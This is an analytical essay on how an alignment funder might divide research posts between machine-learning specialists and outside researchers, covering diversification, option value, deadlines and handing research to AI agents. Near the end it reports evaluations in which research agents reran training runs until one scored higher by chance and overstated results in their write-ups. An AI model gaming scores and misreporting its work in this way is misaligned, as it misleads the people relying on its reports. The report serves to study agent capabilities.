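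They then judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI that starts pretending to be aligned early in its training, or tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models. One uses human ratings of a model's answers, another uses ratings by an AI, and the third trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. The same five conditions might defeat all three, so a funder who backed them all would have much less protection than they might expect from the number of projects.

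Techniques that fail in different ways don't always come from different disciplines. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and much of the theory behind it comes from computational complexity. According to Dung and Mai, debate can expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, but it shares four of its five clear weaknesses with training on human ratings. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is a machine-learning technique. It has only two such weaknesses, one of which it shares with debate. LawZero's "Scientist AI", another machine-learning project, also avoids most of these weaknesses, though it sacrifices a lot of capability. A director could therefore get approaches that fail in different ways without hiring anyone from outside machine learning.

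Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the counts are judgements rather than measurements. Their table also conflicts with their text on iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The table lists it as free of two weaknesses that the text says it may have. The broad pattern is easier to believe than any single entry, because it makes sense that techniques that depend on the same training process would fail together.

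An old experiment in software engineering gives more direct evidence about people. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the programs vote, assuming the teams would rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in 1984 with 27 programs written from one specification by students at two universities. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Those who already had degrees had earned them in fields including mathematics, astronomy, biology, physics and computer science, and their experience of computing work ranged from none to more than ten years.

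Each program was very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, only about 126 tests would have had multiple failures, given each program's failure rate. In two tests, eight programs failed together. The shared faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so studying at different universities didn't prevent them. In one case, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

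The director should take this seriously, because parts of alignment are hard for everyone, such as checking the work of a system that knows more than the people checking it. An economist and an engineer could each design a clever scheme that fails at that step. Still, the experiment is a rather harsh test of diversity, because the students had all studied computing and were all solving a problem somebody else had defined, in the same programming language. Outside researchers in alignment are often valuable because they define the problem differently.

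Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers study what could make all their designs fail at once and alter the designs to prevent it. Before she advertises a post, the director could similarly list the conditions in which her current projects would all fail. She could then ask each candidate whether their approach would still work in any of those conditions. An applicant from machine learning may have a much better answer than one from physics.

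Outside researchers might do better on this test on average. Kidd said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the people who should be looking for new research directions are typically already experts in some other area. This is the opinion of one person who has seen several hundred fellows go through his programme, and it is probably the best available reason to expect diverse disciplines to produce diverse approaches. It is a reason to hire experts who have an idea, but not much of a reason to hire someone whose only qualification is an unusual degree.

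### One funder and the whole field

The calculation so far assumes that the ten posts are the whole workforce. In reality the director is adding ten people to a field that already has many, and this can completely change the best way to divide the posts.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the field has 900 specialists and 100 outside researchers, and that each group's value grows with the square root of its total size. The next person's contribution is roughly their individual value divided by twice the square root of the group's size. That is 6.13 / 60, or about 0.10, for a specialist and 4.90 / 20, or about 0.25, for an outside researcher. Ten hires are too few to change the balance of the field much, so the director should give all ten posts to outside researchers, even though their individual value is lower. The conclusion is the same with leverage weights. If the field had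 500 of each instead, all ten posts should go to specialists.

The 6-to-4 split therefore applies to the whole field. A small funder who copies it is probably making a mistake, unless her ten people form a team that has to work largely on its own. She should find out whether the field has too few or too many outside researchers compared with the best division, and give most of her posts to whichever group is short. Her choice also depends on what other funders do next. If ten of them notice the same shortage and all fill it at once, the last few will push the field past the best division.

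Kidd makes the same distinction. In the interview he compares MATS to an index fund, with a broad range of bets and a few moonshots. But he advises researchers who are very good at developing existing ideas through experiments to keep doing so, and thinks it would be counterproductive for them to look for a new paradigm instead. He says the field's central bets need more people at the margin. He adds that it would be bad if everyone followed this advice, because those bets may fail or need something that only another approach can supply. He also thinks AI safety has historically put too much into whichever agenda looked best.

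His view of what the next hire would add conflicts with the invented example, in which a large majority of specialists makes the next outside researcher more valuable. He could be right if the central approaches are still far from diminishing returns, as in the version of Kitcher's formula where ten people barely make a start. But Edmund Lau and colleagues argue that few approaches have been tried, which counts against his view. Nobody has measured how much the last hundred specialists added. The director could get some idea by asking the teams she funds what they would do with one more person, and whether somebody else would soon do it anyway.

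She also can't assume that the field will balance itself. Kitcher showed that it might if scientists want prizes. When nearly everyone uses the better method, an ambitious chemist may have a better chance of winning with the worse one, because fewer people would share the credit. In his model, this can bring a community close to the best division, sometimes closer than if each scientist chose the method that looked most promising. But if a method needs a critical mass, nobody gains by switching alone, and the community may remain stuck. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move several people at once, and a funder with ten posts can do the same.

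On a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon later slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens, and got qualitatively different results. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that competition for credit ensures the best division of labour. Their criticism concerns the incentives, so it doesn't undermine Kitcher's point that a community may do better with a minority working on the less promising method. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the idea. Geology was better off because they did, even if each of them had chosen a line of work that looked unlikely to succeed.

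### Hedging and minimising regret

Hedging doesn't always mean diversifying, though people often defend a mixed group of researchers as a hedge. A hedge is a bet that pays off in a scenario where the main plan would do badly. Ord describes hedging against early AI as giving somewhat more weight to short timelines than their probability alone would justify. For the director, that means hiring more specialists, since they are the ones who can contribute in time, whereas hedging against a paradigm shift means hiring fewer. She has to decide which scenario worries her most before she can choose between an economist and an engineer as a hedge, and the leverage weights in the formula make that decision explicit.

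A different rule, minimising regret, doesn't use probabilities. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner assigning a population to an established treatment or a new one. The planner knows how well the established treatment works, but only the worst and best that the new one could do. Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have. To minimise the largest possible regret, the planner should give the new treatment to a share (*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*) of the population, where *W* is the value of the established treatment and *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest possible values of the new one.

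Suppose the director is confident that a specialist is worth 6.13, but can say only that an outside researcher is worth between 2 and 9. The formula gives (9 − 6.13) / (9 − 2), or 41%, so she should give four of the ten posts to outside researchers. If outside researchers turn out to be worth 9 each, she will end up 17.2 short of the best possible total, because she gave six posts to specialists. If they turn out to be worth 2 each, she will end up 16.5 short. Hiring ten specialists could have left her 28.7 short, and hiring ten outside researchers could have left her 41.3 short.

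This gives a mixed team without assuming diminishing returns or uncorrelated failures. But it does so whenever the director is unsure which option is better, as Manski makes clear, so the result is no evidence that a mixed team will produce more. If she thought every value between 2 and 9 equally likely, an outside researcher would be worth 5.5 on average, and she would still hire ten specialists if she wanted the highest expected value. Manski adds that splitting lets the planner learn which option works, which is a separate benefit.

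Whether to care about regret or expected value depends partly on who bears the risk. Manski's example is a fatal disease with two possible cures, only one of which works. Each patient can take only one, so no patient can hedge, but a health agency can give each cure to half the population and be certain of saving half. Researchers are like the patients because each has only one career, while a funder is more like the agency. But it isn't obvious that alignment funders should want a guaranteed middling result. If a half-solved alignment problem is nearly as dangerous as an unsolved one, the director should prefer whichever division of posts gives the best chance of solving it, and go back to asking which approaches can succeed where others fail.

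There is also a case for splitting money evenly among all the options. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of a paper by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, explains that an even split comes close to maximising the worst-case expected value when the options are all highly and similarly uncertain. That condition probably doesn't hold here, because the director knows a fair amount about what machine-learning specialists produce and much less about what, say, evolutionary biologists would.

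Manski's rule does take account of it, but the answer depends heavily on the best case the director is willing to imagine. Raising the upper limit from 9 to 12 would increase the outside researchers' share from four posts to six. She should therefore settle on the limits before she calculates the split, and ask someone who doesn't share her enthusiasm for outside researchers to do the same.

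## When to fund other disciplines as an option for later

So far the director has divided her ten posts as if the split were permanent. In practice she can move posts as she learns more about how AI is developing, which gives her another reason to fund a few outside researchers now. Three people might achieve little by themselves, but if the paradigm shifted, she could build on their group instead of starting from nothing. The value of being able to expand a line of work later is called its option value. Funding the small group is like putting down a deposit on a house, which the buyer may lose but which is small compared with the full price and keeps the choice open.

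The option is useful only under three conditions. The director has to learn of the shift early enough before the deadline to act on it. The group has to be able to grow quickly, which takes uncommitted money and people who can train newcomers. And the group has to be in a field that matters under the new paradigm, which is hard to predict, as the history of computer vision showed.

The option can be worth less than it first appears because all three conditions have to hold. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a shift before the deadline. If a shift comes, there is a 60% chance that the news arrives in time, an 80% chance that the group can grow fast enough, and a 50% chance that it is in the right field. The chance that the shift comes and all three conditions hold is then about 10%. If the expanded group would be worth 20 years of a specialist's work, the option is worth about two years.

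Funding a group from another discipline as an option for later means losing what specialists would have produced in the same posts, minus what the group produces while it waits. If that loss is one specialist-year every year, after two years it will exceed what the option is worth. If the group's work is nearly as useful today as a specialist's, the director can keep the group going for a decade and lose little. She therefore loses least by funding fields that help under either paradigm, such as the economics of overseeing someone who knows more than you do, and loses much more by funding a group that can only wait for one particular successor to deep learning.

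### How much time exploration needs

The director can also fund an outside researcher to find out whether an untried approach works. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time is left to use the answer.

Suppose a known approach yields 0.5 units of progress per period. An untried one has a 20% chance of yielding 1 unit per period and otherwise yields nothing, and one period is enough to find out which. With *T* periods left, using the known approach throughout yields 0.5*T*. Trying the new one first, and going back if it fails, yields on average 0.2*T* + 0.8 × 0.5 × (*T* − 1), or 0.6*T* − 0.4. The two are equal when *T* is four, so trying the new approach first yields more on average only if more than four periods remain.

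A period here is one research cycle, long enough to test an idea properly. The fellowship records suggest that a cycle takes an outside researcher one or two years. With one-year cycles, the trial is worth funding if the deadline is more than four years away, after the end of 2030. With two-year cycles, the deadline must fall after the end of 2034. If the deadline is in early 2029, the trial isn't worth funding with either cycle length. These dates assume a 20% chance of success. At 10%, the deadline must be more than nine periods away instead of four.

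This calculation, which favors exploration only when timelines are long, assumes that everyone tries the new approach at once. But only one of the director's ten people needs to try it. If the approach works and the other nine can adopt it immediately, the trial is worthwhile with just two periods left, because it takes one person's time and could double the output of all ten.

This assumes that the other nine could use the idea immediately. If they had to spend a whole period retraining and produced nothing in that time, the trial would be worthwhile only with four or more periods left. So before funding an unusual idea, the director should ask how easily her specialists could use it. Engineers might be able to apply a new rule for judging debates between AI systems within weeks, but they would have to learn a good deal of neuroscience before they could apply a theory of the cortex.

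### When the shift comes late

The value of an existing group depends on how long before the deadline the shift comes. Suppose an existing group can expand in one year, while a new one takes four years to recruit its leaders, learn the problem and train others. The table shows how many useful years each would then have before the deadline.

| Time from shift to deadline | Existing group | New group | Head start |
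|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 years | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A director who had prepared nothing would still get six useful years if the shift came ten years before the deadline, but none if it came two years before. In the second case, she would get useful work only if she had prepared early. The simple argument misses this because it considers only how far away the deadline is. Newcomers to the field would be as late for a shift in 2043 and a deadline in 2045 as for a shift in 2027 and a deadline in 2029.

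Measured in years, the head start is still smaller with two years' warning than with ten. Early preparation matters more in the later shift only if a group's first useful year is worth more than its seventh. That seems likely, since a group usually deals with the most obvious problems first. If value grows with the square root of useful years, the head start is worth 0.55 with ten years' warning, 1.7 with four and 1 with two. Under that assumption, preparation is worth most when the shift leaves slightly too little time to build a new group.

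The option is worth very little if there is hardly any warning. If brain-like AI went from its first impressive result to superintelligence as abruptly as Steven Byrnes expects, the director would have no time to expand anything, and only the work the small group had already finished would help.

### What models of scientific communities add

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how a community should divide its effort. Most of these models leave out deadlines, so the director has to check whether the advice drawn from them still holds under a deadline.

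In the model of chemists with two methods, Kitcher assumes that the ratio between the methods' chances of success is the same over any length of time. A deadline breaks that assumption, because a method that takes three years to learn has no chance of succeeding within two, however promising it is over ten. He also assumes a fixed workforce, which he calls unreasonable, and notes that retraining may hinder moving people between fields. The director can still use his formula if she estimates each group's prospects separately for each deadline.

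The same paper contains a less familiar model that does include a date, which Kitcher calls the "time of reckoning". A community has two rival theories, one of which is true. The more likely one has probability *q*₁ and the other *q*₂. If everyone works on the more likely theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If enough people work on each theory, the community gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, provided the true theory overcomes its current problems by the time of reckoning, which has probability *p*. Dividing the work is better if *p* × *u*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁.

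If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, *u*₁ is 1 and *u*₂ is 0.8, *p* has to be above 25% to justify dividing the work. A community with ten years left might easily exceed that, but one with two years left might not, in which case everybody should work on the more likely theory. A nearer deadline therefore weakens the case for dividing the work, and so does a large reward for acting at once.

Kitcher's philosopher-monarch can assign people to theories. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied researchers who choose for themselves and learn from each other. In his models, as described in Wu and O'Connor's *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), several approaches have different success rates, which nobody knows at the start. Each scientist uses whichever approach looks best so far, then updates their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.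 A run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the best approach, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. A flawed study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and researchers returned to the bacterial explanation only in the 1980s.

In these models, communities can do better when their members know less about each other's results, because disagreement lasts long enough for someone to test each approach properly. But Zollman (2007) also found a robust trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it reaches the right conclusion. A deadline can therefore favor communities that share more results. If the deadline is in five years, a community that would probably be right in 20 is not much use, while a better-connected one might have settled on something good enough by then.

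Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews later models and concludes that diversity helps with hard problems but hardly matters for easy ones, which people tend to solve anyway. Here, a problem is hard if the results are noisy or the best approach is only slightly better than the next. Alignment seems hard in this sense, since researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most.

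Experiments with people give the models some support. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built new technologies out of earlier ones. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to find the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to find them. Wu and O'Connor also cite another experiment, which found that poor connections were generally a disadvantage, so the director shouldn't put much weight on either result.

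Wu and O'Connor focus more than most on the drawbacks of diversity. People who test weaker approaches aren't improving the stronger ones, and agreement takes longer. Researchers who are too stubborn or too isolated sometimes split into permanent camps and never agree. For this reason, Zollman and others want diversity to last only long enough to test the alternatives, then give way to agreement.

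Wu and O'Connor recommend that funders put most of their money into the most promising approaches and systematically reserve smaller amounts for the others. Where switching is expensive, for example because a laboratory has specialised equipment, they would give a few groups long grants to stay with less promising work rather than expect every group to alternate between approaches. This closely resembles funding a small team of researchers from other disciplines. Wu and O'Connor also point out that people who do less promising work accept a greater risk of having nothing to show for it, so funders may owe them some compensation.

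They allow for urgency by favoring more exploration where accuracy matters most and less where a quick, decent answer will do. Alignment may need both accuracy and speed, because a wrong answer could be catastrophic and so could a right one that arrives too late. In individual decision problems, a common strategy is to explore a lot at first and less over time. The director could do the same by ending slow explorations as a deadline approaches, as the four-period calculation also implies.

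None of these models includes a paradigm shift, because the best approach stays the best throughout. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024) study a community in which the best approach changes. Each member repeatedly chooses between two actions, and which one is better can change at random times. Members also benefit from doing the same as their close contacts, whose choices and results they see all the time. They hear about other people only occasionally, through weaker links.

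If everyone is closely connected, they all settle on whichever of the two actions works better now, and nobody notices when the other becomes better. When conditions change fast, such a community does only a little better in the long run than if it chose at random. If it breaks into isolated groups, some group discovers the change, but the rest never hear about it. The best arrangement is a large, closely connected core surrounded by enough small groups that make different choices and occasionally exchange news with it.

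This is the best theoretical case for keeping a few outside groups, but the model almost assumes that the director's three conditions hold. It has only two actions, so a group that differs from the core always has the right alternative ready. The core can switch without retraining. And because Acemoglu and colleagues judge the community by its average payoff over an unlimited time, there is always time to benefit from the news. The director, by contrast, faces many possible fields and perhaps only one shift before a deadline. The model supports keeping some distance between the small group and everyone else, but it doesn't show how many posts the group should have.

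The group also has to report what it finds. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) simulated scientists who judge the same approach by different standards, as a physicist and an engineer might. The simulated communities did much better when members shared every approach they had explored, including those they considered worthless, because another scientist could find those approaches useful. The simulation measures how satisfied scientists are by their own standards, which is very different from whether an AI is safe. Still, asking outside researchers to write up what didn't work takes little effort.

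### Comparison with anytime plans

Funding other disciplines as an option protects the director if the paradigm changes, but it may produce nothing for years. Some AI safety researchers worry more about running out of time and prefer "anytime" plans, which ensure that something usable exists whenever the deadline comes.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety measures that a developer could quickly add to its current training process, because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They accept that foundational research might bring greater benefits, but leave it out of their plan because it could take many years.

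Shah and colleagues keep their options open by deferring work on several risks until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. They justify this by assuming that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in ability while computing power and research effort grow gradually, so researchers should see the deferred risks coming. But they don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, so a warning could come several steps of AI development before the danger and still leave people only months to respond. Waiting requires no funding at first, but it means starting from nothing later, as the new group in the table does.

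Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use "anytime preparedness" more broadly. They propose running projects with different levels of ambition at the same time, so that the best results so far are always ready. Their short-term project adapts an existing model into a guardrail that estimates how likely a request is to cause harm in the worst case. Their long-term project is a new way of training "Scientist AI", the design LawZero is developing. Scientist AI would learn from scratch to estimate how probable an answer is, without reinforcement learning or imitating people. They expect much stronger safety guarantees from the long-term project, but it will take longer.

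This plan is a better pattern for the director because it prepares for an early deadline without giving up slow work. The guardrail will exist if the deadline comes soon, and the more ambitious design might also exist if it comes late. But the two projects need different work, so a funder has to pay for both from the start.

The plan also hedges against an early deadline better than against a fundamentally new kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues use neural networks for both projects, and they say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. If somebody built a much more capable system with a different method, the guardrail might need to be rebuilt with that method too.

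The director can ask a group that she funds as an option for later to follow an anytime plan. For example, a cognitive scientist preparing for a new kind of AI could begin by measuring which errors people make when they check the work of current models. The results would be useful by 2028, and the group could build on them if the paradigm shifted in 2034.

### What to do early

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord considers what kinds of work to do first when a danger may be decades away. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

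Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early. A change of direction helps more the sooner people make it. Training and improvements to how an organisation runs bring benefits over more years. Work that attracts money or people can grow, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on tasks like these and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards.

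That decade is over, and Ord wrote when surveys put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Even his own median for transformative AI is now only about 12 years off. A director who sees a 30% chance of a deadline by early 2029 can't postpone specific research. But Ord's advice still suits the posts she keeps as an option, because those are meant for a later date and an uncertain paradigm.

According to those posts, the group should spend its early years mostly on work that will be useful whatever comes next. It can train people who could lead a larger group, and get to know researchers who might join if the paradigm shifted. Ord accepts that some specific research also has to happen early, because it shows whether a problem is real and makes a field respectable enough to attract others. For example, a small group of neuroscientists could test one idea about how the brain produces kindness,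 to learn whether the subject deserves more people. It would be a mistake to have them design a complete safety plan for an AI that nobody knows how to build.

Ord gives another reason to start early, though he is less sure of it. Some research has "serial depth", meaning each stage must be finished before the next can begin. In such research, twenty people hired in 2034 couldn't do in one year what three people had worked out in sequence over eight. If alignment needs long chains of ideas like this, a small group is worth more than the three years' head start in the table. Ord found that examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, so the director should ask each group which of its steps depend on earlier ones.

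### Reviewing the division

An option is useless if nobody checks whether to use it. If the director reviews her posts every two years, she will act on news of a shift a year late on average. If the shift comes two years before the deadline, that delay and the year needed to expand would leave the expanded group no time to work. With reviews every six months, the average delay is three months, and the expanded group gets about nine useful months. Most reviews can be short. She should also agree on a few signs that would trigger a review immediately.

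Some of the signs to watch follow from DeepMind's reasons for expecting current methods to last, chiefly that companies invest heavily in them and that they have no close competitor. Outsiders may be able to see if either changes. Shah and colleagues also recommend watching how well AI learns new skills from experience, since a large improvement could let a model's goals change during use.

| Sign | What the director might do |
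|---|---|
| Leading companies buy equipment or hire skills that current methods don't need | Ask which of her groups could work on the new method, and prepare to expand it |
| A different method comes close to the best models with far less computing power | Expand the relevant group now, without waiting for the method to win |
| Models become much better at learning during use | Move specialists to alignment methods that allow for this |
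| New forecasts put the deadline within a group's next research cycle | Start no more slow projects, and have current ones write up what they have |
| A group's main idea fails two fair tests | Close the group or give it a different problem |

The threshold in the table is two failures because one misleading study was enough to end a good line of research on ulcers. But the director should fix the number in advance. Otherwise a group can always explain why its latest failure doesn't count, and she will end up with the kind of permanent disagreement that Wu and O'Connor warn about.

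She should also be wary of false alarms, because a new method that gets a lot of attention may turn out to be a modest change within deep learning. Moving half her posts would then waste a year of everybody's work. She could begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as paying for a three-month trial of the new method or finding two people willing to join.

Directors can also lose an option because the group is too small or because it drifts towards what everyone else is doing. A one-person group disappears when that person takes another job, and it may never have had anyone who could train newcomers. Pairing outside researchers with machine-learning engineers gets results sooner, but after two years a physicist on an interpretability team may have become another interpretability researcher. That may be a good use of the post, but the director no longer has the option of using a different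 approach later. A compromise is to give the group its own engineer, let it set its own questions, and hold a joint workshop every few months.

The easiest mistake is to spend the whole budget. A director who has signed five-year contracts for all ten posts can't expand a group in one year, however good her information is. She needs some money in reserve, or an agreement with another funder to provide it if certain signs appear. She should also decide in advance which posts she would reassign, because the people in them will probably be doing good work by then, and she will find it hard to take the posts away for a method that has only just begun to succeed.

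## How AI that does research changes the calculation

So far the director has assumed that people must do all the alignment research. On that assumption, a theory that needs ten more years of work is useless if the deadline comes in three. But AI already does much of the work at AI companies, and it might be able to continue work on a theory that people had no time to finish.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) uses this possibility to defend slow research. He argues that today's researchers determine which ideas will be clear enough to give to AI systems that do research with little supervision. Even a hopelessly incomplete programme could give these systems problems to work on. If nobody has started the programme, people will have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what is worth studying. His main examples are decision theory and agent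 foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals.

Nesov agrees with the simple argument that people won't finish slow work on a short timeline, but he thinks the work can still be worth doing because AI agents could continue it. His argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely, so even a director who was certain of a 2029 deadline could have a reason to hire a theorist. The theorist would need to have work to hand over to the agents, though, and someone who was still learning the field in 2028 wouldn't have any.

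### Who would direct the agents

Nikola Jurkovic, who has since contributed to METR's research, replied to Nesov that somebody has to tell the agents to continue the work. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't pursue it. He thinks researchers should try to make their work credible and get wide agreement on how it would help. He also thinks they should prepare to supervise agents. Companies may go through a period when agents can carry out research but not manage it, and would then want human experts with recognisable credentials. He would postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap.

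If Jurkovic is right, the director should prefer an established economist to a promising graduate student, since a company is more likely to listen to the economist. The director might also fill her theory posts first and leave some of the engineering for later.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks company leaders will matter much less, because no company is far ahead of its rivals and only one needs to sell access to a leading model for outsiders to direct agents themselves. He thinks researchers mainly need to learn how to use agents well. Lucas Teixeira answers that the companies control the computing power and may keep more of it for themselves if AI starts to speed up their own research. Outsiders might then work faster than today and still finish too late, because the companies would reach dangerous AI sooner. Wentworth doubts that computing power would hold alignment research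 back at all.

Events in 2026 have given both sides some support. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that in June a US export-control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to the public, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". By November, the research group Epoch AI was testing newer models from both companies, according to its *Our latest work*. But even a company that sells access to a model can restrict what it does. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which an alignment researcher might want to use it for.

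A temporary restriction could matter a lot if progress is fast. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, suggests that a 90-day gap between public and private models could eventually mean a difference as large as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He would like alignment researchers from many groups to arrange privileged access in advance. A funder could try to negotiate this for all her grantees at once.

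How much computing power alignment researchers need depends on the kind of research they do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. No alignment funder can match that, so work that requires training a leading model will need a company's help. But Anthropic's experiments with research agents on small models cost about $22 an hour for each agent, including the training. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours of agent work. A theorist who mostly needs proofs and small experiments could do a lot with that.

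Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that a shortage of computing power has not prevented this. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but thinks they could still appear later.

### What a tenfold discount implies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objects that short timelines still make slow research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. He says a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but writing it takes time away from work on existing AI systems or on policy. He adds that the paper might point AI agents in the wrong direction. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have committed to slow theory would like a reason to continue.

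He doesn't show how he got the factor of ten, but the director can work out what it implies. The value of an unfinished programme, as a share of what it would be worth if people had time to finish it, is roughly the chance that a handover to agents succeeds multiplied by the chance that the agents wouldn't have found the idea themselves. If they would never have found it, a tenfold discount implies a 10% chance of a successful handover. If they would have found it half the time, the implied chance is 20%. If they would nearly always have found it, the discount is compatible with a handover that is almost certain to succeed.

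A 10% chance is less pessimistic than it sounds, because success requires four things: capable agents exist early enough, people can trust them, somebody gives them the programme and the computing power, and they finish before the deadline. If each has a 56% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 10%.

Slow research still has to meet a high standard under this discount. On the earlier estimates, a machine-learning specialist the director starts recruiting now would do about 16 months of useful work by the end of January 2029. To match that after a tenfold discount, a finished programme would have to be worth about 13 years of a specialist's work. If only one programme in five turns out to be correct, a correct one would have to be worth about 67 years. A general theory of how to oversee systems smarter than people might be worth that much, but most doctoral projects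 wouldn't be.

These figures already compare the theorist with the specialist, so the director shouldn't also subtract the work the specialist could have done. She does need to allow for harm, because a confused theory that misled thousands of agents could be worth less than nothing.

Segerie's suspicion about motives is fair, because people could use Nesov's defence to justify almost any slow project. But the same suspicion applies to specialists, who have their own reasons to believe that experiments on current models are what matters. The best response is to look at what AI agents can do with human ideas.

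### What research agents could do in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published and the agents had never seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method, apparently copied from older ones, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

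Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs until a run scored higher by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing when it reported its results.

The follow-up tests matter more for Nesov's argument. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seem to have been trained on the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text. None of the three matched the original result. If agents can't fully reproduce a finished method from a complete description, they will probably struggle to finish a theory from a sketch. However, the tests covered only one method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

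In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents received no hints about which approaches looked promising. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments.

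The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research. The human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

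The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. But when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

Nesov could point out that these agents had only a question to start from, whereas he wants people to make as much partial progress as they can. A theorist's notes on which ideas are worth trying again might supply some of the judgement the agents lacked.

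Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came closer to testing that. They had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and both sets of runs reached similar scores. After about six hours on average, the agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas, although the people could not test and revise their ideas.

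This counts against the hope that a human start makes a large difference, at least when the results are easy to measure. But all the agents had first read a survey of published research, so Chen and colleagues tested only what one more idea added to that research. In a run on flattery without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% when they had it. There was only one run of each kind, but the result fits Nesov's view that agents do better when they can read work people have already written.

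Together, the studies suggest that handing a research programme over to AI agents is most valuable within a fairly narrow range of ability, where the agents are good enough to continue the programme but not so good that they would have started it themselves. Agents may already be past that range on measurable problems, but they haven't reached it on open-ended ones. The range could be wider if people don't trust even capable agents to choose the research direction.

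AI has helped solve some well-known problems in mathematics, where problems can be stated exactly and proofs can be checked step by step. An alignment theorist who could state a problem that precisely might reasonably expect AI to solve it before 2029. Most alignment problems aren't in that form yet. For instance, there is no agreed definition of an honest AI, and a perfect proof about a poor definition could lead people to trust a system they shouldn't.

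### Which skills become scarce

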